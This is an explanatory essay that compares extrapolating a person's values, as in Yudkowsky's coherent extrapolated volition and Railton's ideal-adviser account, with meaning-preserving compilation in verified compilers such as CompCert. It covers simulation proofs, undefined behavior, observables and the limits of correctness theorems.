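# Extrapolating human values as a meaning-preserving transformation

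## Extrapolated values and whether they are still the person's own

Extrapolating a person's values means working out what they would want if they knew more and thought better. Moral philosophers use the idea to explain what is good for someone, and some AI researchers use it to describe what a very powerful AI system should aim at. Writers in both fields treat the extrapolated values as the person's own, although the person may not hold them yet and may reject them when first told of them. It is an open question what would make them the person's own. Computer science has a possible standard. A compiler rewrites an entire program, and computer scientists can sometimes prove that the new version means the same as the old.

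### Decision and volition

In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2004) introduces the subject with Fred, who is choosing between two boxes, A and B. Fred wants a diamond that is in box B, but he believes it is in box A, so he asks for box A. Yudkowsky calls Fred's choice of box A his decision, and uses "volition" for the sense in which Fred still wants box B. A friend who knew where the diamond was and gave him box A would have done what Fred asked without helping him.

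Yudkowsky describes in four ways what would go wrong if Fred were given box A. Fred would be disappointed on opening it. Later, he would predictably wish he had chosen the other box. He wanted "the box containing the diamond" and named A only because of a guess. And he would have chosen B if he had known the answer to one simple question of fact. All four descriptions support giving him B, so it hardly matters here which is basic, but in other cases it would. For example, a drug might spare Fred both the disappointment and the regret while leaving him with an empty box, but he would still have wanted a diamond and not gotten it.

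The example is easy because the Fred who knows about box B is so close to today's Fred. People say "Fred wants box B" without noticing that they have extrapolated. In Yudkowsky's harder case, Fred is a hunter-gatherer whose people have never heard of artificial intelligence, and we ask what code his volition would choose for a friendly AI. Fred would need years of education before he could answer. He would also have to settle moral questions that he does not yet know how to ask, and perhaps become more intelligent. Different possible futures would probably lead Fred to write different programs, and Yudkowsky wonders whether today's Fred would recognize any of those future selves. Yet some of Fred's present wishes already bear on the code. He would not want anyone to build a machine that covers the solar system with paperclips, even though he may not know what a solar system or a paperclip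 is.

Yudkowsky calls the procedure that leads from Fred to Fred's volition a "dynamic". It starts from knowledge of Fred, possibly a complete readout of his brain, and from other facts, such as where the diamond is. It then does "something complicated" and produces an interpretation of what Fred wants.

### Coherent extrapolated volition

Yudkowsky's paper was an answer to a practical question. If programmers could build an AI far more capable than people, and could choose its aim, what aim should they choose? His proposal, coherent extrapolated volition, is that the AI should first act on what humanity would want under certain improved conditions, to the extent that people's improved wishes agree. He admits that his wording is poetic and explains it phrase by phrase:

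- *Knew more.* The extrapolated person has the relevant facts. Fred, knowing where the diamond is, asks for box B.
- *Thought faster.* The person has more time to think, or thinks better. Someone who plans to reach a banana with an elaborate system of ropes and sticks would, after another week's thought, prefer a neat method that takes three ropes and a teddy bear.
- *Were more the people we wished we were.* People's wishes about their own character count. Fred decides to kill Steve and says that he is protecting others. In fact he hates Steve. He also believes that hatred never justifies killing, and he hopes to become someone who hates nobody. A Fred with less hatred in him would be horrified at the plan, so Yudkowsky leaves the killing out of Fred's volition.
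- *Had grown up farther together.* The extrapolation covers people's influence on one another. It does not picture each of them reaching decisions alone in a padded cell.
- *Where the extrapolation converges rather than diverges.* Some of the future depends on choices that humanity has not made yet, and there the AI leaves the options open.
- *Where our wishes cohere rather than interfere.* The AI acts on agreement between people, and strength counts as well as numbers. A strong, clear preference among 10% of humanity might outweigh a minor and confused one among 60%.
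- *Extrapolated as we wish that extrapolated.* A desire enters the calculation only if the person would want it to.
- *Interpreted as we wish that interpreted.* The procedure can rewrite itself, or replace itself entirely.

The changes to the individual person are of very different kinds. Learning about box B changes one of Fred's beliefs but not his desire for the diamond. The extra week of thought improves the means of getting a banana but leaves the goal the same. In the case of Steve, Fred loses a desire, and the justification for removing it is another of his own desires. Someone who thought that the hatred was truly Fred's, and that he had merely picked up the moral belief from his neighbors, could use the same reasoning to remove the moral belief and keep the hatred. Yudkowsky supports his reading by predicting that Fred's wish to be free of hatred would deepen over the years and outlast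 the myths he now attaches to it. This is some evidence about which desire is more durable, but weaker evidence about which is more truly Fred's.

A later restatement, Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, reduces the improvements to three. People would know everything the AI knew. They would think as fast as the AI and consider all the arguments. They would know themselves perfectly and have better self-control. The article concedes that even phrases like "know more" and "extrapolate a human" seem complicated and value-laden. Two alignment papers from 2026 continue to contrast their aims with this proposal. In *Position*, Kazeev and Phan object that the proposal still judges correctness by what humanity would want. In *Positive Alignment*, Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues decline to assume that human flourishing extrapolates to a coherent endpoint.

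### Spread, muddle and distance

Yudkowsky also proposes three measures of an extrapolation, which he calls ad hoc and expects to replace.

*Spread* is unpredictability in the result. If the best prediction is a 30% chance that Fred will want a banana tomorrow, his volition about the banana has spread. *Muddle* is self-contradiction, as when Fred would not want the banana if he got it but would complain indignantly if he did not. *Distance* is how hard it would be to explain the volition to the person as they are now, along with the degree to which the extrapolation went by "firm steps". Fred's actual decision is the zero point of the scale. At short distance, Fred would readily agree once he heard the explanation. At medium distance, he would need long education and argument, after which the conclusion would look obvious. At long distance, he would find the volition incomprehensible, which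 Yudkowsky distinguishes from finding it outrageous.

When he wrote the paper, Yudkowsky wanted distance, spread and muddle to weaken the AI's license to act, and to weaken it faster for "do this" than for "don't do that". Suppose there is an 80% chance that our remote future selves would prize cheesecake enormously, for no reason that we can follow. That may be a poor reason to fill present lives with cheesecake, but it is probably a good reason to stop people from destroying the cheesecakes that exist. If spread and muddle grow too large, a young AI should leave the problem pending and call a programmer, or shut down in an orderly way, rather than guess. He sets a stricter rule for people who help other people, because they extrapolate badly and are prone to meddling. They should go no further than the friend would readily agree to, and should accept the friend's decision if he has heard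 the argument and still disagrees.

Distance is the measure most relevant to whether the extrapolated values are still the person's own, because it starts from the actual person. But values can be hard to explain to someone and still be their own. Most adults hold values that would have baffled them at age five, and few would say that those values therefore belong to someone else. The phrase about firm steps is more promising, but it comes with no test of firmness, which is roughly what the question requires.

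### Full-information accounts of value

Philosophers worked on individual extrapolation well before 2004. On a full-information (or ideal-adviser) account of value, what is good for a person is what they would want for themselves if they had all the relevant information and reasoned without error. Peter Railton (1986), in *Moral Realism*, gives a detailed version and credits Richard Brandt's earlier work on "rational desire". Michael Smith, in his part of the symposium *Dispositional Theories of Value* by Smith, Lewis and Johnston (1989), describes a wider family of theories that analyze value as a disposition to take a favorable attitude toward something under suitable conditions. David Lewis (1999), in *Dispositional theories of value*, proposes that something of the right kind is a value exactly when we would be inclined to value it under ideal conditions. He adds that one must still say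 which conditions are ideal and who "we" are. Joe Carlsmith's essay *On the limits of idealized values* defines a general form in which something is valuable relative to an agent because the agent would have certain attitudes toward it after "some sort of idealization procedure".

Railton's version adds a refinement that matters for any comparison of a person's values before and after extrapolation. He imagines giving an actual person, A, full knowledge of himself and his surroundings, unlimited powers of thought and imagination, and faultless instrumental reasoning, and he calls the result A+. Railton then asks what A+ would want A to want if A+ were to find himself in A's place. He doesn't ask what A+ wants for himself, because their circumstances differ. For example, A may badly need more information, which A+ has no use for.

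Railton's example is Lonnie, a traveler who feels miserable in a foreign country and craves a glass of milk. Lonnie is dehydrated, and milk would make him worse. Lonnie-Plus, the version of Lonnie who knows this, would want Lonnie to want clear liquids. Railton insists that clear liquids are good for Lonnie because of facts about Lonnie, including his constitution, his existing tastes and his ability to acquire new ones, and not because Lonnie-Plus wishes it. Lonnie-Plus forms his wish in response to those facts, so the extrapolation can be right or wrong about them.

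Railton sees a difficulty in reaching A+, because giving someone that much information may disturb the psychology one set out to measure. He calls for a "perturbation theory" to deal with this. He hopes to reach A+ through many small changes of belief, but notes that this depends on their order not mattering in the end. Zhuang (2025), in *An Objection to Railton's Full-Information Analysis of Non-Moral Value*, argues that Railton's account can hardly achieve all its goals, and David Enoch has challenged theories of this kind to explain why they idealize.

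### The potted plant

Yudkowsky warns that calling a procedure "extrapolating volition" does not make it so. He writes that someone could apply the label to a process that imagines Fred replaced with a potted plant and decodes the waving of its leaves. Nobody would accept the result as Fred's volition, but it is surprisingly hard to say which condition the process violates.

Yudkowsky comments that Fred would object. Fred surely would, but people also object to extrapolations that Yudkowsky considers sound. The Fred who has resolved to kill Steve might object to being told that his volition is against it. Yudkowsky also imagines Americans of 1800 looking at the America of 2000, and supposes that even most abolitionists would have recoiled from interracial marriage. If people's objections before extrapolation were enough to disqualify the result, they would rule out nearly all moral growth.

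Approval after the transformation is also a poor test. The plant fails it because a plant cannot approve of anything, but a procedure that filled Fred with new desires and made him delighted to have them would pass. Even if the plant's leaves happened to spell out "box B", which is the right answer, the process would still not have extrapolated Fred's volition, so the silly output is not the only problem.

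A better diagnosis is that the output does not depend on what Fred wants. The leaves would wave the same way if Steve took his place. Dependence is necessary but not sufficient, because a procedure that turned each of Fred's desires into its opposite would also depend on them completely. The missing condition has to be a relation between the input values and the output values that is loose enough to let Fred move from box A to box B, but strict enough to rule out both the plant and the reversal.

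### Why a compiler is a candidate model

A compiler is a program that translates code people can read (the source) into instructions a processor can carry out (the target). Along the way, it may drop the names the programmer chose, reorder steps, and do some of the arithmetic in advance. For example, if the source multiplies 60 by 60 to get the number of seconds in an hour, the target may just contain 3,600. Little of the original text remains, but this doesn't matter as long as the target does what the source specifies.

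Computer scientists can state that requirement exactly. *Automating the Analysis and Improvement of Dynamic Programming Algorithms* (2026) defines a transformation as semantics-preserving if the source and the target assign the same values. *Mechanized semantics* (2010) gives a small example, the translation of a single expression. The compiled code should compute the expression's value and put it on top of the stack, where the machine keeps intermediate results, without branching or changing the stored variables. Xavier Leroy's *A formally verified compiler back-end* (2009) proves that compilation preserves meaning for a much larger piece of software.

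If this model were applied to values, the source would be a person's present values and the target would be their extrapolated values. The model is attractive because it lets nearly everything change while specifying what must stay the same. A "compiler" that ignored its input and always produced the same program would fail the test, and the plant fails for the same reason. A compiler that read the source carefully but reversed every answer would also fail. The test doesn't require approval from the person as they are now or as they would be after extrapolation.

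There is no established theory of meaning-preserving extrapolation. Compiler verification and the philosophy of idealized values developed separately, and the comparison between them is exploratory. The nearest idea in Yudkowsky's paper is an "abstract invariant" that stays fixed while an AI modifies its own goal system. He raises it as a requirement on the AI, not as a test of whether an extrapolated Fred still has Fred's values.

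The main difficulty with the comparison already appears in the simplest case, the two boxes. Fred asks for box A before the extrapolation and box B afterwards. If the meaning of his values lies in what he would ask for, extrapolation has changed it. If it lies in his wanting the diamond, the meaning has survived and extrapolation has corrected his beliefs. The second reading handles the boxes well but doesn't settle the case of Steve, where one of Fred's desires goes and another stays. Nobody has written a rule that fixes which features of Fred's values count as their meaning, as a programming language can have for its programs.

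## What a verified compiler proves

CompCert is a C compiler that Xavier Leroy, Sandrine Blazy and their colleagues built for software whose failure could kill people, such as aircraft flight controls. It comes with a proof that the machine code it produces behaves as the C program prescribes, and a computer has checked every step of that proof. According to CompCert's manual, the theorem covers any source program that the compiler accepts and compiles. The observable behavior of the compiled code either matches a behavior that the source program allows or "improves on" one, in a sense explained below.

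The theorem applies only when the compiler finishes without reporting an error. Leroy notes in *Formal verification of a realistic compiler* that a compiler that rejected every program would therefore count as verified, although nobody could use it. The theorem rules out silent mistakes, but ordinary testing is needed to check whether the compiler accepts the programs people want to compile.

### Observable behavior

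A running program passes through a great many internal states that nobody outside it can see. CompCert's semantics ignores them and keeps a trace, which is a list of the program's dealings with the outside world. Each time the program calls an outside function, for example to print a number, the trace gains an entry with the function's name, the values that went in and the value that came back. Reads from and writes to hardware devices go into the trace too. A behavior is a trace together with one of three outcomes:

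- *Termination.* The program reaches a final state and returns an exit code.
- *Divergence.* The program runs forever. A controller that keeps reading a sensor has an infinite trace, while an empty loop has an empty one.
- *Going wrong.* The program reaches a state from which the semantics defines no next step, for instance because it has to divide by zero.

Behavior does not include execution time or memory use, so a compiled program that prints the same things but takes ten times as long as expected still has the same behavior. This omission matters for programs that must meet deadlines or protect secrets.

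Leroy and his colleagues had to draw this boundary between outputs and internal steps before they could prove anything. They write only about programs and don't draw the parallels with Fred, but his case also needs a boundary, to settle whether his request for box A counts as an output or an internal step.

### Grades of preservation

In *A formally verified compiler back-end*, Leroy writes S ⇓ B for "program S can run with observable behavior B" and sets out several notions of preservation. The strongest is equality:

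∀B, S ⇓ B ⟺ C ⇓ B

The source and the compiled code have exactly the same set of possible behaviors. Leroy calls this bisimulation. A weaker notion keeps only one direction:

∀B, C ⇓ B ⟹ S ⇓ B

Everything the compiled code can do is something the source allowed, though the source may have allowed more. This is refinement, or backward simulation. Weaker again is a version that applies only to safe sources, meaning programs none of whose possible behaviors goes wrong:

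S safe ⟹ (∀B, C ⇓ B ⟹ S ⇓ B)

If the source can crash, this version promises nothing. Finally, one can pick a specification, Spec, which is a condition on behaviors that excludes going wrong, and ask only that compilation preserve it:

S ⊨ Spec ⟹ C ⊨ Spec

Here S ⊨ Spec means that every possible behavior of S satisfies Spec. Suppose the specification is "print a prime number". If the source prints 7 and the compiled code prints 11, both satisfy the specification, but none of the three stronger notions holds.

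The version for safe sources implies that the compiler preserves every specification. If S meets Spec, then S cannot go wrong, so each behavior of C is also a behavior of S and therefore meets Spec. Conversely, preserving every specification implies the version for safe sources, because "is one of the behaviors of S" is itself a specification. Preserving only one specification gives the compiler more freedom, but somebody has to write that specification, and Leroy points out that changing it can mean redoing the proof. "Fred gets a diamond" would be one such specification. It permits giving him box B, but also many outcomes that Fred might hate, since it covers nothing else he cares about.

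Leroy's 2009 proof for CompCert aims to show that if a source program cannot go wrong, every behavior of the compiled code is one the source allows. Equality, which requires the two to have identical behaviors, is too strict because C leaves some choices open, and a compiler that settles one produces code with fewer behaviors than the source. Compilers also remove useless computations, including some that would have crashed. This rules out both equality and refinement for all programs, since even under refinement a source that always goes wrong must compile to code that always goes wrong.

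### A compiler small enough to prove by hand

The small example above, translating a single expression, was also the subject of the first published proof of a compiler, in 1967. That compiler translated arithmetic expressions into code for a stack machine. *Verified compilation* (Blazy, 2023) gives the complete compiler in a few lines.

The source language has numbers, variables and sums. A store s assigns a number to each variable, and the semantics gives every expression a value:

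- val(s, n) = n, for a number n
- val(s, x) = s(x), for a variable x
- val(s, a₁ + a₂) = val(s, a₁) + val(s, a₂)

The target machine has a stack and three instructions. Const n puts the number n on top of the stack, Var x puts the value of x there, and Add replaces the top two numbers with their sum. The compiler turns a number n into Const n and a variable x into Var x. For a sum a₁ + a₂, it writes the code for a₁, then the code for a₂, then Add.

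For example, x + 3 becomes Var x, Const 3, Add. If x is 4, the stack holds 4 after the first instruction, 3 on top of 4 after the second, and 7 after the third.

The theorem is that this always works. For every store s and every expression a, running the compiled code from an empty stack leaves exactly one number, the value of a:

run(s, empty, compile(a)) = val(s, a) :: empty

The notation n :: k means the stack k with n placed on top. The natural way to prove the theorem is induction on the structure of the expression, assuming the result for the two parts of a sum and deriving it for the whole. As it stands, this fails. When the code for a₂ starts, the value of a₁ is already on the stack, so an assumption about empty stacks does not apply. The remedy is to prove something stronger, for an arbitrary starting stack k:

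run(s, k, compile(a)) = val(s, a) :: k

For addition, we assume that this holds for a₁ and a₂ whatever the starting stack, and call their values n₁ and n₂.

1. The code for a₁ starts from k. By the assumption about a₁, it leaves n₁ :: k.
2. The code for a₂ starts from n₁ :: k. The assumption about a₂ covers every stack, including this one, so the code leaves n₂ :: n₁ :: k.
3. Add takes off n₂ and n₁ and puts back their sum, leaving (n₁ + n₂) :: k.

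The source semantics gives a₁ + a₂ the value n₁ + n₂, so this is the stack that the theorem requires. A number or a variable compiles to one instruction, and those cases follow from what the instruction does. Every expression is built from finitely many numbers, variables and sums, so the result holds for every expression. Taking k to be empty gives the original theorem.

The argument can cover infinitely many expressions without running any of them because the value of a sum depends only on the values of its parts. A person's values may not combine this way. The weight that Fred's hatred of Steve should carry seems to depend on Fred's other beliefs and hopes, so if a proof handled the hatred and the moral belief separately, there might be no way to combine the results.

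### Simulation

Arithmetic expressions always finish, so the proof only has to compare final results. Programs with loops may never finish, so Leroy and Blazy compare the source and the target one step at a time.

People verifying a compiler first define a relation, written s ~ t, that says which target states t correspond to which source states s. Then they prove three things. First, the starting states correspond. Second, if s ~ t and s is final, then t is final with the same exit code. Third, if s ~ t and the source can step from s to s′, then the target can go from t to some t′ with the same inputs and outputs, and s′ ~ t′. The third condition is usually drawn as a square, called a simulation diagram, with the source's step down one side and the target's down the other. Stacking these squares covers a whole run.

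In the simplest kind of diagram, the target takes exactly one step for each step of the source. CompCert's register allocation works this way. Before this pass, a program can store intermediate results in any number of temporary variables. The processor has only a few registers, so the pass assigns a location φ(r) to each temporary variable r and lets several variables share a location if the program never needs them at the same time.

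For two states to correspond, Leroy requires a temporary variable r to have the same value as its location φ(r) only if r is live, meaning that the program may still read r before overwriting it. The values of dead variables can't affect anything that happens later, so the compiler can overwrite them. The purpose of the pass is to let variables share locations, which they could hardly ever do if the relation required equal values for dead variables too. Most of the thought in such a proof goes into choosing the relation, and Leroy describes checking the steps afterwards as routine.

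Source and target steps often do not match one for one. The assignment x := x + 1 is a single step in Blazy's source language but takes four instructions on the stack machine: push x, push 1, add, and store the result. This is fine because the target can take several steps to complete a square, but a problem arises when it takes none, such as when a compiler removes an instruction that does nothing.

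Blazy's example is a loop that runs forever and does nothing. Suppose a faulty compiler replaces it with a single instruction that does nothing and then stops. Each step of the source loop is silent, meaning it has no input or output. The target can match each of these steps by taking no step itself, so every square closes. But their behaviors differ, because the source runs forever and the target stops.

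The solution is to assign each source state a natural number, called its measure, and to let the target take no step only when the measure decreases. Since a natural number can't decrease forever, the target must take a step after finitely many silent source steps, so if the source runs forever, the target does too. The faulty compilation of the empty loop now fails the test because the loop returns to an earlier state, whose measure would have to be smaller than itself. Any ordering without infinite descending chains can replace the natural numbers. *Theory Simulation*, a formal version for the proof assistant Isabelle, attaches the decreasing quantity to the match between two states instead of to the source state alone.

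Simulations that start from the source's steps prove that the compiled code can do whatever the source can do, apart from going wrong:

∀B ∉ Wrong, S ⇓ B ⟹ C ⇓ B

Leroy proves a simulation from source to target, which shows that the compiled code can behave in any way a safe source can. Refinement is the converse, that the compiled code has only behaviors the source allows. Leroy works from source to target because a single source step, such as a function call, often becomes a series of target steps, and partway through that series there may be no source state to compare with. The simulation alone doesn't rule out extra behaviors in the compiled code, but a short argument does if the target language is deterministic, meaning that each program has only one behavior once its inputs are fixed. Let b be a behavior of the compiled code and b′ a behavior of a safe source. By the simulation, the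 compiled code can also behave as b′. It has only one behavior, so b and b′ are the same.

### Why fifteen passes are as good as one

CompCert translates C into assembly language in 15 passes, using 8 intermediate languages. Its developers prove each pass separately and then combine the results. Suppose one pass turns a program S into I, and the next turns I into the compiled program C. Under refinement, every behavior of C is a behavior of I, and every behavior of I is a behavior of S, so every behavior of C is a behavior of S. If the guarantee covers only safe sources, the proof must also show that I is safe before the second pass's guarantee can apply. I is safe whenever S is, because every behavior of I is a behavior of S.

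This depends on the guarantee being exact. If each pass only kept the program's behavior within 1% of what it had been, on some scale, the changes could add up to much more than 1% over fifteen passes. Unlike inclusion and equality, "nearly the same" is not a transitive relation. In his notion of distance, Yudkowsky counts firm steps in an extrapolation's favor. But a chain of steps is only as reliable as a single step if the relation that makes each step firm also holds between the start and end of the chain.

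Composition requires a formal semantics for every intermediate language. For the hunter-gatherer Fred, this would mean defining what his values mean at every stage of his education. But a reader can understand the final theorem without understanding the intermediate stages. Leroy (2016), in *Formally verifying a compiler*, lists what a reader had to understand at the time: 2,500 lines for the semantics of C, 400 for assembly language and 4,500 for supporting definitions such as machine arithmetic. The list does not include the roughly 10,000 lines that generate and optimize code. The developers can add a pass without changing the final theorem.

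### Two kinds of freedom

C gives a compiler two quite different kinds of freedom. *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2011) counts 52 kinds of unspecified behavior and 191 kinds of undefined behavior in the 1999 C standard.

Where behavior is unspecified, the language permits several results and the compiler may pick one. In Blazy's example, a variable x starts at 0, a function f adds 1 to x and returns the new value, and a function g subtracts 1 from x and returns the new value. If f runs first, the functions return 1 and 0, so f() + g() is 1. If g runs first, it returns −1 and f returns 0, so the sum is −1. C does not fix the order, so both answers are correct. The compiler chooses an order, which leaves the compiled program with only one of these answers. If the compiled program gave 2, the compilation would be incorrect.

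According to Leroy, CompCert's proof first goes from C with an unspecified evaluation order to C with a fixed one and shows directly that this step is a refinement. Later passes don't have to choose an order, so simulations that start from the source's steps are enough for the rest of the proof.

Undefined behavior puts no limit on what the compiled program may do. In another of Blazy's examples, a program divides 1 by 0, stores the result in a variable it never uses, and ends. According to the semantics, this program goes wrong at the division. But because nothing uses the result, the compiler removes the division as dead code, and the compiled program ends normally. Blazy gives two justifications for allowing this. Someone may already have shown, by analyzing the source, that the program never goes wrong. Failing that, the C standard makes the programmer responsible for avoiding such errors.

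The result isn't always so harmless. If a program has an array containing 12 and 34 and tries to print a third element, the compiled code doesn't check the array's bounds, so it generally prints an arbitrary number and carries on. Leroy also describes a program that reads memory through a pointer and only afterwards tests whether the pointer was null. Reading through a null pointer is undefined, so the compiler may assume the pointer was not null and delete the test. This makes the code faster, but Leroy acknowledges that undefined behavior also opens security holes. The designers of C chose to leave this behavior undefined, whereas Java has the same run-time errors but defines what happens, typically by stopping the computation with an exception.

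"Improves on" covers these cases. In Leroy's definition, a behavior b of the compiled code improves on a behavior b′ of the source if either

- b and b′ are the same, or
- b′ goes wrong after a trace t, and b is any behavior whose trace begins with t.

Suppose the source program reads an input, prints 5 and then divides by zero. The compiled code must also read the input and print 5. After that it may stop, print something else or run forever. This guarantee is stronger than what the C standard requires, since on a strict reading a program that contains undefined behavior may misbehave from the start. It is also stronger than the 2009 guarantee for safe sources, which doesn't apply if any possible behavior of the source goes wrong.

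An improvement in this sense doesn't have to make anything better for anybody. In Blazy's example, the division by zero happens before the program has printed anything, so its trace is empty, and every trace begins with the empty trace. Any behavior therefore counts as an improvement on that crash, whether the compiled program ends normally or prints insults forever.

The difference between the two freedoms would matter a great deal for values. If Fred doesn't mind which of two careers he follows, an extrapolation that picks either one stays within what he allows. If he has never faced anything like the question, his values may not determine an answer, and treating that as undefined behavior would allow any answer. Nobody has a list of which cases are of which kind for Fred. The C standard at least tries to provide one for C, though *The Trusted Computing Base of the CompCert Verified Compiler*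 (Monniaux and Boulmé, 2022) calls the distinction "rather complex" for evaluation order.

### CompCert's extent and record

CompCert's project page records version 3.17 in February 2026. The compiler accepts almost all of the 2011 version of C and produces code for ARM, PowerPC, RISC-V and x86 processors. That code runs about twice as fast as code that GCC, a widely used compiler, produces without optimization, and about 10% slower than GCC's code at its first optimization level. The proof covers about 90% of the compiler's algorithms, including every optimization. It leaves out some of the early processing of the C text and the final assembling and linking.

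In March 2026, the project announced that CompCert had qualified for use in a flight computer of the ATR 42/72 aircraft. This was the first time a maker of critical avionics software could claim certification credit for using a particular compiler. AbsInt's *Successful qualification of CompCert for the Multi-Function Computer New Generation* (2026) explains that the credit concerns whether properties of the source code carry over to the object code. *Certified Compilation in the TELEPERM XS Nuclear Safety I&C Platform* (2026) describes CompCert's use in nuclear plant safety systems, where engineers strictly avoid compiler extensions that the proof does not cover.

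The best-known test of CompCert is an old one that used Csmith, a program Yang and colleagues wrote to generate random C programs, each with only one correct result. They compiled each program with several compilers and compared the outputs. If one compiler's output differed from the majority, that compiler probably had a bug. Over three years they reported more than 325 bugs to 11 development teams. Every compiler they tested, including CompCert, silently produced wrong code at some point.

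Six of CompCert's errors were in its front end, the part that first processes the C text, which the proof did not yet cover. In one, CompCert got a comparison between −1 and a logical value wrong because it treated the numbers as unsigned. Another problem came from the formal description of PowerPC assembly language, which omitted the requirement that a certain number fit into 16 bits. The assembler caught those cases. Yang and colleagues found errors in the middle part of every other compiler they tested, where optimization happens, but found none there in CompCert. By early 2011 the version under development had gone through about six CPU-years of testing without a wrong-code error. Csmith's programs did not use floating-point numbers, strings or recursion, so the testing provides no evidence about how CompCert handled those.

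The 16-bit error is more instructive because the proof was sound but the definition it relied on was wrong. Monniaux and Boulmé list other places where mistakes can enter. About one critical bug a year has been found in the proof assistant itself, although Monniaux and Boulmé think it highly unlikely that such a bug would let a faulty optimization through by accident. They also describe a program with two arrays of the same name, one declared inside the other's scope. CompCert once used the wrong array's size and reserved three bytes instead of four.

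Leroy considers the definitions the most delicate matter. He contrasts his theorem with Fermat's Last Theorem, whose statement needs little more than addition, multiplication and powers, so almost anyone can see it is the right statement. CompCert's theorem needs thousands of lines of definitions, which people can only review, test and prove further things about. For some parts of the compiler, such as the parser, it isn't even clear what the definition should be. The parser turns a program's text into the structure that the semantics interprets. In his 2009 overview, Leroy asks what the text could mean other than what that structure means. Without an independent answer, there is nothing to check the parser against. The same difficulty would arise in the first step of extrapolation, going from Fred himself to a description of his values.

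## What compiler correctness leaves out

Even if every definition behind CompCert matched the C standard exactly, the compiled code could still lack something the programmer cared about. *The Correctness-Security Gap in Compiler Optimization* (D'Silva, Payer and Song, 2015) collects examples of the gap named in its title, where a compiler makes a change that researchers have formally proved correct but that removes a protection the programmer had built into the source.

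### Leftover memory and timing

In one of their examples, a function reads a password into a temporary array, computes a hash of it (a scrambled version from which the password is hard to recover), overwrites the array with zeros and returns the hash. The programmer added the zeros so that nobody who later gets hold of the computer's memory can find the password. But the program never reads the array again, so the overwrite is what compiler writers call a dead store, which compilers delete to save time. GCC does this by default whenever optimization is on. The compiled function returns the same hash but leaves the password in memory.

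Here C's semantics omits an observable, the contents of memory that the program has given up. In the C standard's idealized machine, a local variable ceases to exist when its function returns, so there is no fact about what it contains afterwards. On a real machine, the password stays in memory until something overwrites it, and an attacker may reach it through a memory dump or a bug elsewhere in the program.

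Another example is a cryptographic routine that takes one of two branches, depending on whether part of a secret key equals a certain number. The programmer has made both branches do the same amount of arithmetic. One of them computes 2 × 15 + 3 three times and adds the results. A standard optimization, common subexpression elimination, computes the value once and multiplies it by 3. The result is the same, but that branch now finishes sooner, so anyone who can time the routine learns something about the key.

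In this case the missing observable is execution time, which the C standard does not constrain. D'Silva and colleagues add that correctness proofs often treat evaluating a whole expression as a single step, which hides how many operations it involves.

They define an observer by which states of a program the observer can see and what the observer can see of them. Suppose one program sets x to 5 and y to x + 1, and another sets x to 3 and y to x + 3. An observer who sees only the final value of y can't tell them apart, because y is 6 in both. Neither can an observer who sees only whether each variable is odd or even, because x is odd and y is even in both. An observer who sees the final values of both x and y can tell them apart. Whether the two programs are equivalent therefore depends on which observer is specified.

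D'Silva and colleagues then describe a correctness proof as a game. An analyst looks for a run of the compiled code that reveals something the source would not, and the compiler writer tries to match it with a run of the source. When the compiler deletes a dead store, the compiler writer wins if only the inputs and results of functions are visible, but the analyst wins if leftover memory is visible too. The two games have the same rules and use the same proof technique, and differ only in what an observer can see.

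In *Breaking Bad*, Schneider, Lain and colleagues (2024) looked for timing problems of this kind in eight widely used cryptographic libraries. They compiled the libraries with many versions of two common compilers for six kinds of processor, then compared runs with different secret keys, for a total of 44,604 tests. Where programmers had used arithmetic to avoid branching on a secret, compilers often replaced it with a branch or memory access that depends on the secret. This happened even in code whose source had been formally proven free of such leaks. Schneider and colleagues did not check whether an attacker could exploit each case.

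People disagree about who is at fault. Xu, Lu and colleagues write in *Silent Bugs Matter* that compiler developers expect programmers to follow the language specification strictly, while programmers may wrongly assume that their code is secure. The theorem can't settle this because it takes the list of observables as given. If timing is added to the list, researchers can prove theorems about it. *FreeSBee* (2026) notes that some compilers provably preserve constant-time behavior, meaning that timing does not depend on secrets.

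### A theorem that every compiler satisfies

The choice of observables can also make a correctness theorem empty. Abate, Blanco and colleagues (2019), in *Trace-Relating Compiler Correctness and Secure Compilation*, study a general theorem in which source and target traces need not be equal. Somebody chooses a relation, s ~ t, that says which source traces s match which target traces t. With W for a source program, W↓ for its compiled version and ⇝ for "can produce the trace", a compiler is correct if

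∀W ∀t, W↓ ⇝ t ⟹ ∃s, s ~ t and W ⇝ s

In words, everything the compiled program does must be related to something the source could have done. If the relation is equality, this is ordinary refinement. Other relations are useful in practice. For example, the correctness theorem for CakeML, another verified compiler, allows the compiled program to stop early if it runs out of memory, which can't happen in the source semantics.

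But if the relation matches every source trace with every target trace, then every compiler is correct. Abate and colleagues give a less obvious example, in which s matches t whenever some program can produce s and its compiled version can produce t. Every compiler is correct under this definition too, because the compiler itself determines which traces match.

Applied to values, the first relation would allow the potted plant. The second corresponds to a more tempting mistake, which is to argue that extrapolated values mean the same as Fred's present ones because extrapolation led from one to the other. This uses the extrapolation procedure to define the standard for judging that procedure.

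In *The Next 700 Compiler Correctness Theorems*, Patterson and Ahmed (2019) similarly construct a true theorem that nobody can understand without first understanding the compiler. They say it would be better to tell the reader to read the compiler and check that it matches their expectations.

### Why there are several theorems

Patterson and Ahmed also imagine a compiler that turns true into false and false into true. If it swaps the branches of every test as well, complete programs behave as they should, and the compiler is correct, because the swap only changes how the two values are represented. But if a programmer combines the compiled code with a library that uses the ordinary representation, each will treat the other's true as false and false as true.

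Whole-program correctness covers only complete programs, so it doesn't apply to such combinations. Yet nearly all real programs use libraries, which programmers often compile separately or write in another language. Researchers have therefore proved several other theorems, which differ in the combinations they cover.

Correctness for separate compilation covers parts that all come from the same compiler. CompCert has had such a theorem since version 2.7, and the researchers who developed the theorem found a bug in CompCert that appears only when parts are compiled separately. A more general theorem also covers code from other compilers, as long as it corresponds to something the source language could express. Other theorems also cover machine code that does things the source language can't. This last kind is closest to how people use compilers, but its guarantee is harder to state because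 it requires defining what it means to combine a source program with code that has no source version.

Full abstraction requires that two program parts be indistinguishable after compilation exactly when they were indistinguishable before, meaning that no surrounding code can tell them apart. Suppose two parts are identical except that one stores the number 5 in a private variable and the other stores 6. If the source language keeps private variables private, and neither part reveals its number, no surrounding code can tell them apart. In machine code, the surrounding code may be able to read the number directly from memory. A fully abstract compiler has to prevent the surrounding code from telling the parts apart this way, so the guarantee appeals to people who want to protect secrets.

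But full abstraction can't replace correctness. A compiler that swapped "yes" and "no" in everything programs print would keep indistinguishable programs indistinguishable and distinguishable ones distinguishable, yet every answer would be wrong. Similarly, full abstraction alone would not rule out a procedure that reverses all of Fred's desires.

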